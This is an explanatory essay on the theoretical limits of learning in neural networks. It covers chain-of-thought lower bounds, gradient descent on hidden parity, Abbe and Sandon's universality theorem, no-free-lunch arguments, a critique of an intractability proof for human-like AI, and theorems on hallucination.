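*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves minimum lengths for the chain of thought on several problems, again without relying on any unproven conjecture. The bounds are the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. For parity, the chain has to grow about as fast as the input string, because fixing a few bits can still stop the model from using most of the others, and each token it writes lets it use only a little more of the input. This result applies to hard attention; Chiang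 and Cholak's transformer, which averages over all positions, needs no chain for parity.

Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound also covers soft attention. An ordinary computer can simulate a transformer that writes *t* tokens on an input of length *n* in about *t*² + *n*² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Complexity theorists have proved that some problems can be solved in about *n*⁴ steps but not in substantially fewer. To solve such a problem, the transformer must write nearly *n*² tokens, or about a million for an input of a thousand tokens. No choice of weights can reduce this number much, because the simulation would then solve the problem faster than is possible. The argument depends only on how much work the network does per token, so a new architecture can need substantially fewer tokens only if it does more work on each.

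## What gradient descent can and cannot learn

Nearly all networks are trained by gradient descent, so a new architecture would not avoid a limit on gradient descent itself. Theorists have looked for such a limit mainly by studying a harder form of parity, in which the learner has to discover which bits matter.

### Parity over a hidden subset

Someone picks a secret subset of the positions in a 50-bit string. The learner receives random strings, each labeled with the parity of the bits in that subset, and has to predict the labels of new strings. There are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, or about 10¹⁵.

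Ordinary algebra solves this problem. Give each position an unknown that equals 1 if the position belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. If a string has label 1, the unknowns at the positions where it has a 1 add up to an odd number. That is a linear equation, and about 60 random examples nearly always provide enough equations for a computer to find all 50 unknowns in a fraction of a second.

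Gradient descent gets its information in another form. Write the labels as 1 and −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. For any weight, the derivative of the loss, averaged over all inputs, is

average of (output × slope) − average of (label × slope),

where the slope is how fast the output rises with that weight on a given input. Only the second average involves the labels, so it contains everything the gradient can reveal about the subset. It measures the correlation between the slope and the hidden parity.

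Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, because flipping a bit that belongs to only one of the subsets changes only one of the answers. A function that matches one parity perfectly therefore has zero correlation with every other parity. More generally, the squares of a function's correlations with all the parities add up to its mean square. If the slope has a mean square of 1, that total is shared among 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) parities, and a typical correlation is the square root of 1/2⁵⁰, or about 0.00000003, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the right one.

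In practice, trainers estimate the average from a sample of *B* examples. The estimate is off by roughly 1/√*B*, so the signal stands out from the sampling noise only when *B* is around 10¹⁵, which is about the number of different 50-bit strings.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves that if the possible target functions are all uncorrelated with each other, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most *G*² divided by the number of targets, where *G* bounds how steeply the network's output changes with its weights. For parities over *n* bits, this is *G*²/2ⁿ. The proof assumes only that the network is differentiable, so making it deeper or wider doesn't help. Learning is difficult because the gradient contains almost no information about the target almost everywhere, not because of local minima.

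Their experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 10*n* ReLU units, enough to compute every parity on *n* bits. Training took longer as *n* grew, and at around 30 bits the accuracy was still at chance when they stopped. Each parity is defined by a subset of the positions, and 30 positions have only about a billion subsets, so a computer could have tried them all.

Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, ran a similar test with pictures. Each picture was a 13-by-13 grid with black dots in about half its squares, and the label was the parity of the number of dots. A network with three hidden layers learned the labels of 1,000 training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Solving linear equations would have found the rule from fewer than 200 pictures.

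### Learning from averages

In the 1990s, Michael Kearns defined the *statistical query* model, in which a learner receives estimates of averages instead of individual examples. For each query, the learner chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives its average to within a tolerance τ. For example, it can query how often the first bit and the label are both 1.

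Parity is hard in this model because a query's squared correlations with the parities add up to at most 1. So no query can have a correlation larger than τ with more than 1/τ² of them, and for all the others, the same standard answer is within the tolerance. With τ = 0.001, a query rules out at most a million subsets, so a learner with 10¹⁵ possible subsets needs about a billion queries. For 100 bits, it needs about 10²⁴ queries.

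Training on averaged gradients fits this model, because each derivative is an average over examples and rounding error acts as the tolerance. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved a version with random noise instead of worst-case errors. They considered networks of polynomial size, with any architecture and any initial weights, trained on the full gradient for fewer than 2^(*n*/10) steps. If the gradient contains noise with a variance of at least 2^(−*n*/10), and the learning rate and derivatives aren't extremely large, such training gains at most a vanishingly small advantage over chance on long strings. The same amount of noise in the labels would be harmless, since one could round it away and solve the equations as before.

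Parities over smaller subsets are easier to learn because there are fewer candidates. If the subset contains 3 of the 50 positions, there are 19,600 possibilities, and a typical correlation is about 0.007, which is large enough to detect. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that ordinary networks learn such sparse parities with SGD, even when some labels are wrong. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), theorists conjecture that standard fully connected networks need on the order of *n*^(*k*−1) steps to learn a parity of *k* bits out of *n*, and have proved this under specific assumptions. Ignoring constant factors, that is 2,500 steps for 3 bits out of 50 and 2 × 10¹⁵ for 10 bits, so the parity becomes unlearnable in practice as the subset grows.

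### The universality theorem

Abbe and Sandon proved in the same 2020 paper that SGD can learn hidden parity, although the results above suggest that deep learning can't. They also proved that SGD can learn everything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

Their theorem concerns *function distributions*. A function distribution is a rule for drawing a yes-or-no function of *n* bits at random, together with a rule for drawing inputs. Hidden parity is one, with a random subset and random strings. A learner receives examples labelled by the function that came up, and its accuracy is the probability that it labels a fresh input correctly. The theorem then runs:

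- Suppose that some algorithm learns a function distribution with accuracy α, in polynomial time and from polynomially many examples.
- Then there is a network of polynomial size, with initial weights that one can construct in polynomial time without knowing which function came up.
- SGD, using one example per step for polynomially many steps, trains this network to accuracy α, minus an amount that shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

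The function must be unknown in advance, because otherwise one could start with weights that already compute it. Each example also comes with two random bits, which the network needs for randomised algorithms and for a trick described below.

### How the construction works

An efficient learning algorithm has a memory made of bits. It uses each example and the old values of the bits to compute new values for some of them, and it computes answers from the input and the memory. Ordinary logic circuits can do both computations. Abbe and Sandon build these circuits into the network and use SGD to change the memory.

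The first difficulty is that training would damage the circuits. Abbe and Sandon prevent this with an activation function that equals 2 for all inputs above 1.5 and −2 for all inputs below −1.5. A unit for AND adds its two inputs, each either 2 (true) or −2 (false), and subtracts 2. If both inputs are true, the sum is 2 and the output is 2. If one is false, the sum is −2, and if both are, it is −6, so the output is −2 in either case. Every sum falls where the function is flat and its derivative is zero, so SGD doesn't change the circuit's weights.

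Each memory bit is the sign of a weight. The circuit can open or close two paths from this weight to the output. While both are closed, the weight doesn't affect the loss, so it stays unchanged. When the circuit opens one of them and the network's output is wrong, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is no longer zero. Abbe and Sandon choose the learning rate so that a single step exactly negates the weight, which flips the bit.

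In the remaining steps, the output is correct, so the loss and all its derivatives are zero and SGD changes nothing. To work around this, the network takes one of the random bits as a guess at the label and outputs the opposite. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the step stores the example with its correct label. If the guess is wrong, the output is right, and the network ignores the example. The network ignores half the examples this way, but chance decides which half, so the stored ones are still a fair sample.

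For hidden parity, the network stores examples until it can combine them to make any string. Suppose it has stored 1100 with label 1 and 0110 with label 0, and the new string is 1010. This string is the exclusive-or of the other two, so whatever the hidden subset is, its label must be the exclusive-or of their labels, which is 1. If the stored examples can't be combined to make the new string, the network tries to store the new example. For 50-bit strings, it needs 2,550 memory bits for the examples and 6 more to count them, and it finishes after about 100 examples.

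The network is impractical as constructed. Abbe and Sandon note that it requires at least 10⁷⁹ memory units because repeated cubing shrinks its signals. They add that a gentler activation function would lower the minimum to around 1,000.

### What averaging destroys

The two results of 2020 differ in how many examples each training step uses. With one example per step, the update can store that whole example in the weights. Averaging over many examples mixes them, and for parity this cancels nearly everything that distinguishes one subset from another.

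Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that what gradient descent can learn depends on how precisely it computes the average over each batch. Suppose that a batch contains four examples, each a string of bits. The share that begin with a 1 must be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, so if the error is smaller than ⅛, rounding recovers the exact count. If two of the four begin with a 1, the network can take a fresh batch and measure how many examples begin with a 1 and also have a 1 as their second bit, and so on. Once only one example in a batch matches the bits chosen so far, the averages for the remaining positions give the rest of its bits. Averages this precise can therefore yield complete examples, on which any learning algorithm can run as usual.

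With *b* examples per batch and gradients rounded to multiples of ρ, Abbe and colleagues obtain these results for networks and training runs of polynomial size:

| Batch size and rounding | What SGD can learn with the best choice of network |
|---|---|
| *b* × ρ below ⅛ | Everything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples |
| In between | Unknown |
| *b* × ρ² above a constant times log *n* | Only what statistical queries can learn |

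For a batch of 1,000, 13 bits of precision are enough to reach the first row. Even training on the full set of m examples at every step becomes universal if ρ is less than 1/(8m), which takes 23 bits for a million examples. So the claim that full-gradient training cannot learn parity depends on limited precision, because the gradient still contains the information about the hidden subset, but only in its last digits.

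The failure that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2017 has the same condition. Their result covers every architecture, but its formal statement assumes a small arbitrary error in each gradient, and their experiment started from ordinary initial weights.

Precision matters even more for an older and better-known universality theorem. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks are *Turing complete*, meaning they can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, but a network has a fixed number of units, so Siegelmann and Sontag encoded the whole tape in the units' values.

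They did it with stacks, which are lists where one can add or remove items only at the top. A base-4 number can hold a stack of bits, with the digit 1 representing a zero and the digit 3 representing a one. A stack with a one on top of a zero is then 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To put a second one on top, the network divides by 4 and adds 3/4, which gives 0.953125. To remove it, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which gives 0.8125 again. These are weighted sums, so ordinary units can compute them. Two stacks can replace a tape, one for each side of the machine's current position.

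Each item on the stack takes two more binary digits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, enough for twelve items, while a million items require two million digits in one unit. At any fixed precision, a fixed network has only finitely many possible states, so it cannot simulate every Turing machine. If the weights may be arbitrary real numbers, Siegelmann and Sontag's networks can even compute functions that no Turing machine can, because a single weight can encode an infinite table of answers. This makes the assumption of unlimited precision look rather generous. Their proof also doesn't involve any training.

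### Limits that remain for every efficient learner

The converse of the 2020 theorem is easy to prove. SGD on a network of polynomial size is itself an efficient algorithm, so anything it learns in polynomially many steps is efficiently learnable. If designers may choose any network and any initial weights, deep learning can therefore learn exactly the function distributions that are efficiently learnable from examples. Abbe and Sandon conclude that "negative results about deep learning cannot be obtained without further constraints", such as large batches with noise or random initial weights.

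Any polynomial-time limit on deep learning as a whole must therefore also apply to every efficient learner. Other limits may apply only to some architectures or to a particular way of training them.

Limits of the last kind probably exist. Abbe and colleagues, citing a 1994 paper by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant among others, point out that an algorithm that could learn every function computable in polynomial time would break cryptography. One version of the argument uses public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a private key can read it. Anyone can produce as many examples as they like by encrypting their own messages, with the encrypted text as the input and the last bit of the message as the label. Someone who has the private key can compute this bit quickly, so a network of moderate size can too. But a learner that could predict the bit from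 the examples could be used to read part of other people's messages without the key. For RSA, a widely used system, predicting the last bit noticeably better than chance is as hard as decrypting the whole message.

A second example is hidden parity with errors in the labels. Suppose one label in ten is wrong. The algebraic method labels a new 50-bit string by combining about 25 stored examples, and the result is right only if an even number of their labels are wrong. This happens with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8²⁵, or 50.2 per cent, which is hardly better than a coin toss. More examples don't fix the method, and the best known algorithms for long strings take nearly exponential time.

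These limits hold even for architectures that nobody has designed yet, if the underlying conjectures are true. But people can't read encrypted messages without the key either, so the limits are little help in predicting whether machines will match people.

### Who finds the network?

The 2020 theorem is less encouraging for deep learning in practice than it first appears, because the circuit in Abbe and Sandon's network does the learning and SGD only stores the results. Building the network for parity, for example, requires already knowing how to solve linear equations. Abbe and Sandon remark that a practitioner may have no obvious reason to replace a learning algorithm with SGD in this way.

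In theory, one doesn't need to know the algorithm. Abbe and Sandon mention that a single network could emulate a *meta-algorithm*, which learns whatever is learnable within a given polynomial bound on time and examples. Such a meta-algorithm could run every possible learning program up to a certain length and keep the one that predicts best. If the right program is 1,000 bits long, however, there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length. The theory treats this number as a constant because it doesn't grow with the input, but trying that many programs is infeasible in practice, as in the assembly-code problem.

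Abbe and colleagues don't think modern deep learning works like their constructions, which need a very specific set of initial weights. They also warn that the theorem doesn't mean that any particular network can learn everything. They would like to find a class of initial weights that is broad enough to include what practitioners use but rules out artificial constructions like theirs. They cite a result that even a mild restriction, requiring the network's output to start near zero, can significantly change what training can achieve.

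Practitioners usually start from random weights, and Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from such weights fails, even without noise or rounding, whenever the target function has almost no correlation with what a random network computes. In their 2018 paper they explain why this would not affect most tasks people care about. The objects in a photograph, for example, are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network has a reasonable chance of responding to the colour of a pixel, so training can start there and improve in small steps. Hidden parity has no such starting point, because getting most of the subset right is no better than getting none of it right.

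In April 2022, jylin04 raised a related objection on the Effective Altruism Forum. *A review of the bio anchors report*, which assesses Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI might arrive, argues that the universal approximation theorem for feedforward networks is not positive evidence that deep learning will produce such AI. The review adds that nobody knows how to specify a space of architectures that both contains one capable of general intelligence and is small enough to search efficiently. This problem remains even under Abbe and Sandon's theorem, which, unlike universal approximation, takes training into account. Their theorem guarantees that the space can contain a capable architecture if some efficient learning algorithm would suffice, but it does not help make the space small enough to search efficiently.

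The theorem does refute one argument against deep learning, namely that training by gradients must exclude some tasks that other efficient methods can learn.

### Help with the intermediate steps

A much more practical way to make hidden parity learnable is to provide labels for the intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The network received several images at once and had to output whether the number of lines with a given slope was odd or even. When training used only the final answer, it slowed sharply as the number of images grew, until it made no visible progress in 20,000 training steps. When the network also received the slope of each line as a label, 2,500 steps were enough.

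*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that such labels can make an unlearnable task learnable. In its version of hidden parity, the answer is the parity of a hidden half of the bits. With 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets of 32. Each training example also includes the parities of 16 pairs of relevant bits, then the parities of pairs of those results, and so on up to the answer, for a total of 31 labels.

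Each label depends on only two earlier items, with 2,016 possible pairs for the first label and fewer than 4,400 for the last. A gradient can easily distinguish so few candidates. Wies and colleagues showed that a simple recurrent network trained this way with SGD learns the whole task in a polynomial number of training steps. After training, the network produces the intermediate results itself. If each of the 31 steps in the calculation fails in one case out of 1,000, the final answer is wrong in at most about 3 per cent of cases.

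They extended this to every function that an ordinary program can compute in polynomial time, given labels for the program's intermediate steps. These include the cryptographic functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from inputs and answers alone. The two results are compatible because the extra labels contain information that the answers don't reveal in any usable form.

Language models get this kind of help when they train on worked solutions. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki showed in 2024 that transformers can efficiently learn hidden parity from examples with a chain of thought. Their model still had to write out the chain each time it answered. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can then learn to answer without the chain if trainers remove it gradually. The proof gives the network an activation function that is 0 on even numbers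 and 1 on odd ones, so part of the solution is built in and training only has to find the subset.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has a similar result for a deeper network, which uses log₂ *k* layers for a parity of *k* bits (five layers for 32 bits) and is trained in one stage per layer. According to the same paper, no method that relies on polynomially many approximate gradients can beat chance by a meaningful amount without intermediate labels. So the finished network can compute the answer in one pass, but such methods could not have trained it to do so without those labels.

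Experiments support this distinction between learning a function and computing it. In *Ceiling of a Task*, small transformers had to find the parity of a whole string without writing a chain of thought. When trained only on the final answer, they reached 66 per cent accuracy on 8-bit strings and 50 per cent on longer ones. When training also included the correct running result at every position, 15 of 18 runs solved the task. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly gives a much better theoretical guarantee for learning whole-string parity when intermediate steps are available.

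Supplying every step for every example takes a lot of work and may not be necessary. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describes a method that shows a model part of a worked solution and adjusts how much it reveals during training. The method succeeded on a long chain of small parities, while ordinary fine-tuning followed by standard reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, did not.

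Somebody still has to know the steps, at least for some examples. People have written down many worked solutions for arithmetic and programming, and a model can learn from them. Nobody can write such solutions for a parity whose subset is unknown. For encryption, the useful intermediate labels are the steps of decrypting a message, which only the owner of the private key can produce.

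## Proofs meant to cover every learning algorithm, including those not yet invented

Nobody knows what learning algorithms people will invent in the next twenty years, so it seems that nobody can say what those algorithms will be unable to do. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for this kind of modesty.

### Popper on predicting discoveries

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the idea that history obeys laws from which one can foretell its course. The core of his argument, which Mises Wire also examines, has three steps:

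1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Rational methods cannot predict how human knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore they cannot predict the course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. If someone works out today what physicists will discover in 2040, then we know it today, and nobody will discover it in 2040. In *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the point with a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. When his friends ask what a wheel is, he has to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so he invents it.

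Architectures fit this pattern well. Predicting the transformer in 2015 would have required explaining how attention could replace the recurrent loop, and anyone who could explain that could have built the transformer. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton did make a good but vaguer prediction about attention that year.

It can be possible to know that all future architectures will fail at something without being able to list them. Popper claimed only to have ruled out predictions of developments that depend on new knowledge, and some facts don't depend on it. For example, a patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without studying the drawings, because the conservation of energy applies to every machine. Even if nobody could know such limits in advance, this would help defenders of the language claim only a little, since they can't describe the architecture that will succeed either.

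### A limit that came before the codes

In 1948, Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proved a limit on every code for sending messages over a noisy channel, including codes nobody had thought of yet.

Suppose that a line carries bits and flips each one with probability 0.11. The sender can transmit every bit three times and let the receiver take a majority vote. This reduces the error rate from 11 per cent to about 3.4 per cent, but the message takes three times as long. More repetition makes errors rarer and transmission slower still, so one might expect that nearly perfect communication has to be extremely slow. Shannon proved that it doesn't. The capacity of this line, in message bits per transmitted bit, is

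1 + 0.11 × log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 × log₂ 0.89 = 0.5.

For every rate below one half, there are codes that make errors as rare as one likes, but no such codes exist for higher rates.

A counting argument explains the upper limit. The line flips about 110 of every 1,000 bits sent, and there are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ ways to choose which, so each message can arrive as any of about 2⁵⁰⁰ strings. The receiver can tell two messages apart only if their sets of strings hardly overlap. Since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings in all, there is room for about 2⁵⁰⁰ messages, or 500 bits' worth, whatever code is used.

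Shannon showed that good codes exist by choosing codes at random and proving that they work well on average. He had no practical way to use one, because a receiver might have to compare each incoming string with an enormous number of possible messages. For decades, the codes that engineers could decode in practice stayed well short of the limit.

In 1993, Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, in which two simple decoders repeatedly exchange their estimates of each bit. Their example sent two bits over a radio channel for every message bit. For such a code, Shannon's limit on the energy per message bit, relative to the noise, is 0 decibels. Without any code, a transmitter needs about 9.6 decibels, or nine times the energy at the limit, to keep errors down to one bit in 100,000. The turbo code achieved that error rate at 0.7 decibels, 17 per cent above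 the limit, which no later code has crossed or ever will.

Shannon did not foresee turbo codes, so his limit on them does not refute Popper's argument. To set that limit, he needed an exact description of what the line does to the bits and of what counts as getting the message through. Once both are fixed, every code must draw on the same limited supply of distinguishable strings. A limit on methods that don't exist yet is possible when one can specify the task completely without mentioning the method and can find something that every method must use up.

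Learning has limits of this kind too. In the hidden-parity problem with 50 bits, there are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, but 40 labels can come out in only 2⁴⁰ ways. A learner that has seen 40 examples therefore has a chance of at most 1 in 1,024 of naming the right subset. This limit holds for gradient descent, algebra and any method invented later, but it assumes that the subset is chosen at random, with all subsets equally likely. Nobody has such a description for conversation or scientific research, so proving a limit on learning these things requires a different assumption.

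### Averaging over every possible world

One option is to assume nothing about the world and average over all possibilities. In 1996, David Wolpert proved *no-free-lunch* theorems showing that if every possible target function is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on inputs they haven't seen.

A small case shows how the proof works. There are eight strings of three bits, and 2⁸ = 256 functions that label each string 0 or 1. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of six strings. Four of the 256 functions agree with those labels, one for each way to label the remaining two strings. If the learner predicts 0 for both, it gets two right under one of the four functions, one right under two of them, and none right under the last. It averages one right out of two, no better than tossing a coin. Any other prediction gives the same average.

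This theorem applies to people as well as to every future algorithm. Yet people learn a great deal, so the assumption must describe our world poorly.

For inputs of 20 bits, a function is a table of about a million answers. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of such a table is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. There are so few short programs that fewer than one table in 1,024 can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. Nearly all the functions in Wolpert's average are therefore lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody could learn from examples.

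In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people care about are very different from most of those the theorem averages over. They argue that these problems share a good deal of structure, that highly complex data are extremely uncommon in practice, and that neural networks have biases that suit this structure well. They also point to theoretical learners that can learn from low-complexity data just by preferring low complexity.

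The theorem still implies that a learner of this kind, if it does better than chance on functions that short programs can compute, must do worse than chance on others. But it can spread the extra errors over an astronomical number of patternless functions that it will never encounter, so they don't matter in practice.

A learner still has to favour some functions over others before it sees any data, and mathematics doesn't guarantee that the ones it favours suit the world it is in. Whether they do is an empirical question. A learner could also be well suited to photographs and badly suited to some other kind of data, but the theorem doesn't identify which kind.

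### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". The proof is meant to cover every way of learning from data, present or future.

The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw samples of what people do in different situations, without errors or bias, and may use any learning method. The proof also assumes that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists and Ingenia only has to find it.

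In the formal version, a situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. *B* is the set of possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia samples pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution *D* and receives a size limit *K*. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than *K* whose algorithm *A* satisfies

probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

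The fraction is the accuracy of random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) may be small, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If there are two behaviours, one of them appropriate, and the margin is 1/*n*², then an accuracy of 50.01 per cent is enough for situations of 100 bits. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that is not negligible. These requirements are very weak, so a proof that nobody can meet them would be remarkable.

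The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard, in this case Perfect-vs-Chance. In Perfect-vs-Chance, we are given samples of labelled strings and promised that either an efficient program of size at most *k* predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does better than chance by more than a tiny amount. The problem is to determine which. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this is NP-hard.

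Now suppose that some method *M* solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. One could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and their labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run *M* on the samples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If it clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

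If a perfect program exists, *M* will eventually find one that beats chance; otherwise there is none to find. *M* would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, and if they are right, *M* cannot exist either.

van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions. Any AI system that people build within the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", with errors in exponentially many situations, however human it may look in lenient tests. Learning separate abilities and combining them won't help, they argue, because that would be another fast way to solve the whole problem.

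### What the reduction used

The reduction runs *M* on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe the problem as somewhat unnatural, with no special connection to human cognition. *M* could therefore work on human behaviour and fail on these samples without contradiction.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. In the criticised paper's description of the engineer's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the appendix *M* has to work for any *D* that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. The theorem is therefore about learning arbitrary functions from examples, and it was already well known, for instance from cryptography, that some easily computed functions are hard to learn.

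To show that the argument is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the same proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet convolutional networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also apply to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which hardly requires learning.

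The mistake is easier to see by analogy with the satisfiability problem, in which one must decide whether some assignment of true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list. The general problem is NP-complete, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves only two variables. Showing that a particular puzzle is hard therefore requires examining that puzzle. Likewise, the proof about AI-by-Learning establishes that every fast learner fails on *some* distribution, but leaves open whether they all fail on human behaviour.

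van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, since they gave Ingenia perfect data and a low bar. Guerzhoy answers that they made the task easier in some ways and possibly much harder in another, by requiring success on every distribution. A lower bound for the harder task is not a lower bound for the original one.

Defenders of the proof can reply that human behaviour is nearly as varied as an arbitrary distribution. People can think about anything, and van Rooij and colleagues stress that human intelligence applies to arbitrary new problems. They also emphasise the condition that a computer can sample *D* in polynomial time, which excludes the wildest distributions. According to Guerzhoy, this condition excludes far too little. It allows distributions in which people routinely produce strings that break the rules of syntax, or answer every question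 with a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Real behaviour is far more orderly. A record of human chess moves, for example, has to follow the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy considers a better version of the reply. People can carry out algorithms, perhaps any algorithm, so the record of human behaviour might include the outputs of functions that nobody can learn. For example, someone could encrypt a message by hand with a secret key. But working memory is small, so people do long calculations on paper, and if the data include what they write down, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. If the data include neither the key nor the intermediate steps, the outputs may well be unlearnable, but other people couldn't predict them either. And the algorithms people actually carry out may mostly be known ones, whose code could be in the training data.

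Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, because one cannot reduce a hard problem to an undefined distribution. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the preferences that a learner brings to its data. These can let a learner do well on the distribution that matters even if it does badly on most others, as convolutional networks do with photographs. Perhaps no one will ever find the right biases for human-level AI. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, and nobody else has shown it either.

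These objections seem decisive against the theorem as a limit on AI. The theorem does refute the idea that some fast method could learn every efficiently computable behaviour from data, but few people need that idea. Van Rooij and colleagues also dispute the claim that human-level AI is *inevitable*, arguing that anyone who makes that claim must provably have a tractable procedure. Objecting that nobody has one is reasonable, but people could already make that objection before the theorem, and it doesn't show that such AI is "astronomically unlikely".

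In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they assert. Some skeptics argue that no computer could do what people do with language, others that it would take too long, that a language model cannot represent the necessary function, or that language isn't computation. A surprising number of the arguments are about learnability, including LeCun's argument that language models lack world models. A large enough network could represent a world model, so the dispute is about whether it can learn one from text. Guerzhoy also classifies the proof about Ingenia as a claim about learnability, and says that its precision made the error possible to find.

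In the same paper, Guerzhoy tries to use the appeal to complexity against those who make it. If no physical process could produce beings with human-level language without solving an intractable problem, then their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely. Guerzhoy suggests that it would be more reasonable to doubt the conjecture that P differs from NP than to accept this. This is a good reply to the claim that producing such beings is intractable by *any* means, but it has less force against a claim about learning from recorded behaviour, which is not how evolution worked.

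### Must language models make things up?

Language models sometimes produce false statements that sound plausible, which researchers call *hallucinations*. Several papers argue that hallucinations are inevitable. Their theorems are correct, but what the theorems imply depends heavily on how each paper defines a hallucination.

In Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, the definition is any disagreement between a computable language model and a computable function that gives the right answers. Their argument is a version of Cantor's diagonal argument, which mathematicians use to show that a list must leave something out. Put all the models in a list and all the questions in another. Then choose the right answer to each question so that it differs from the answer of the model with the same number:

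| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Right answer | no | no | yes |

The function is defined so that model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 is wrong about question 2, and so on. If each model appears in the list infinitely often, each is wrong infinitely often. The function is computable, because a computer can run each model and reverse its output. More data or a better architecture won't help, because any model that the procedure can list is already in the list.

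The proof covers every future language model, as intended, but also every encyclopedia with a search function and every person who follows a fixed procedure. The answers in the table are right only because somebody defined them to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues infer that because their formal world is part of the real one, hallucinations are inevitable in reality too. But it doesn't follow that any question people ask has an answer defined this way.

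The theorem also does not limit how often a model goes wrong, since infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues accept the diagonal argument but prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. They conclude that arguments of this type cannot explain the errors of actual models. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) assumes that the world may present situations unlike those in the training data. That is a more realistic source of error, but it brings back the question of how much structure new situations share with old ones.

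Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a more useful theorem, because it gives a rate. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. The chance that the next such statement will contain a new fact is then 2,000/10,000, or 20 per cent, according to a classical estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

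A model that imitates its training data well should therefore state birthdays that aren't in the data about 20 per cent of the time. Nothing in the data indicates which of the 365 dates is right for a new person, so nearly all of these statements will be false. Under the theorem, the hallucination rate for such facts will be close to the share that appear exactly once in the training data, even if the data contain no errors. The result doesn't depend on the transformer or any other architecture.

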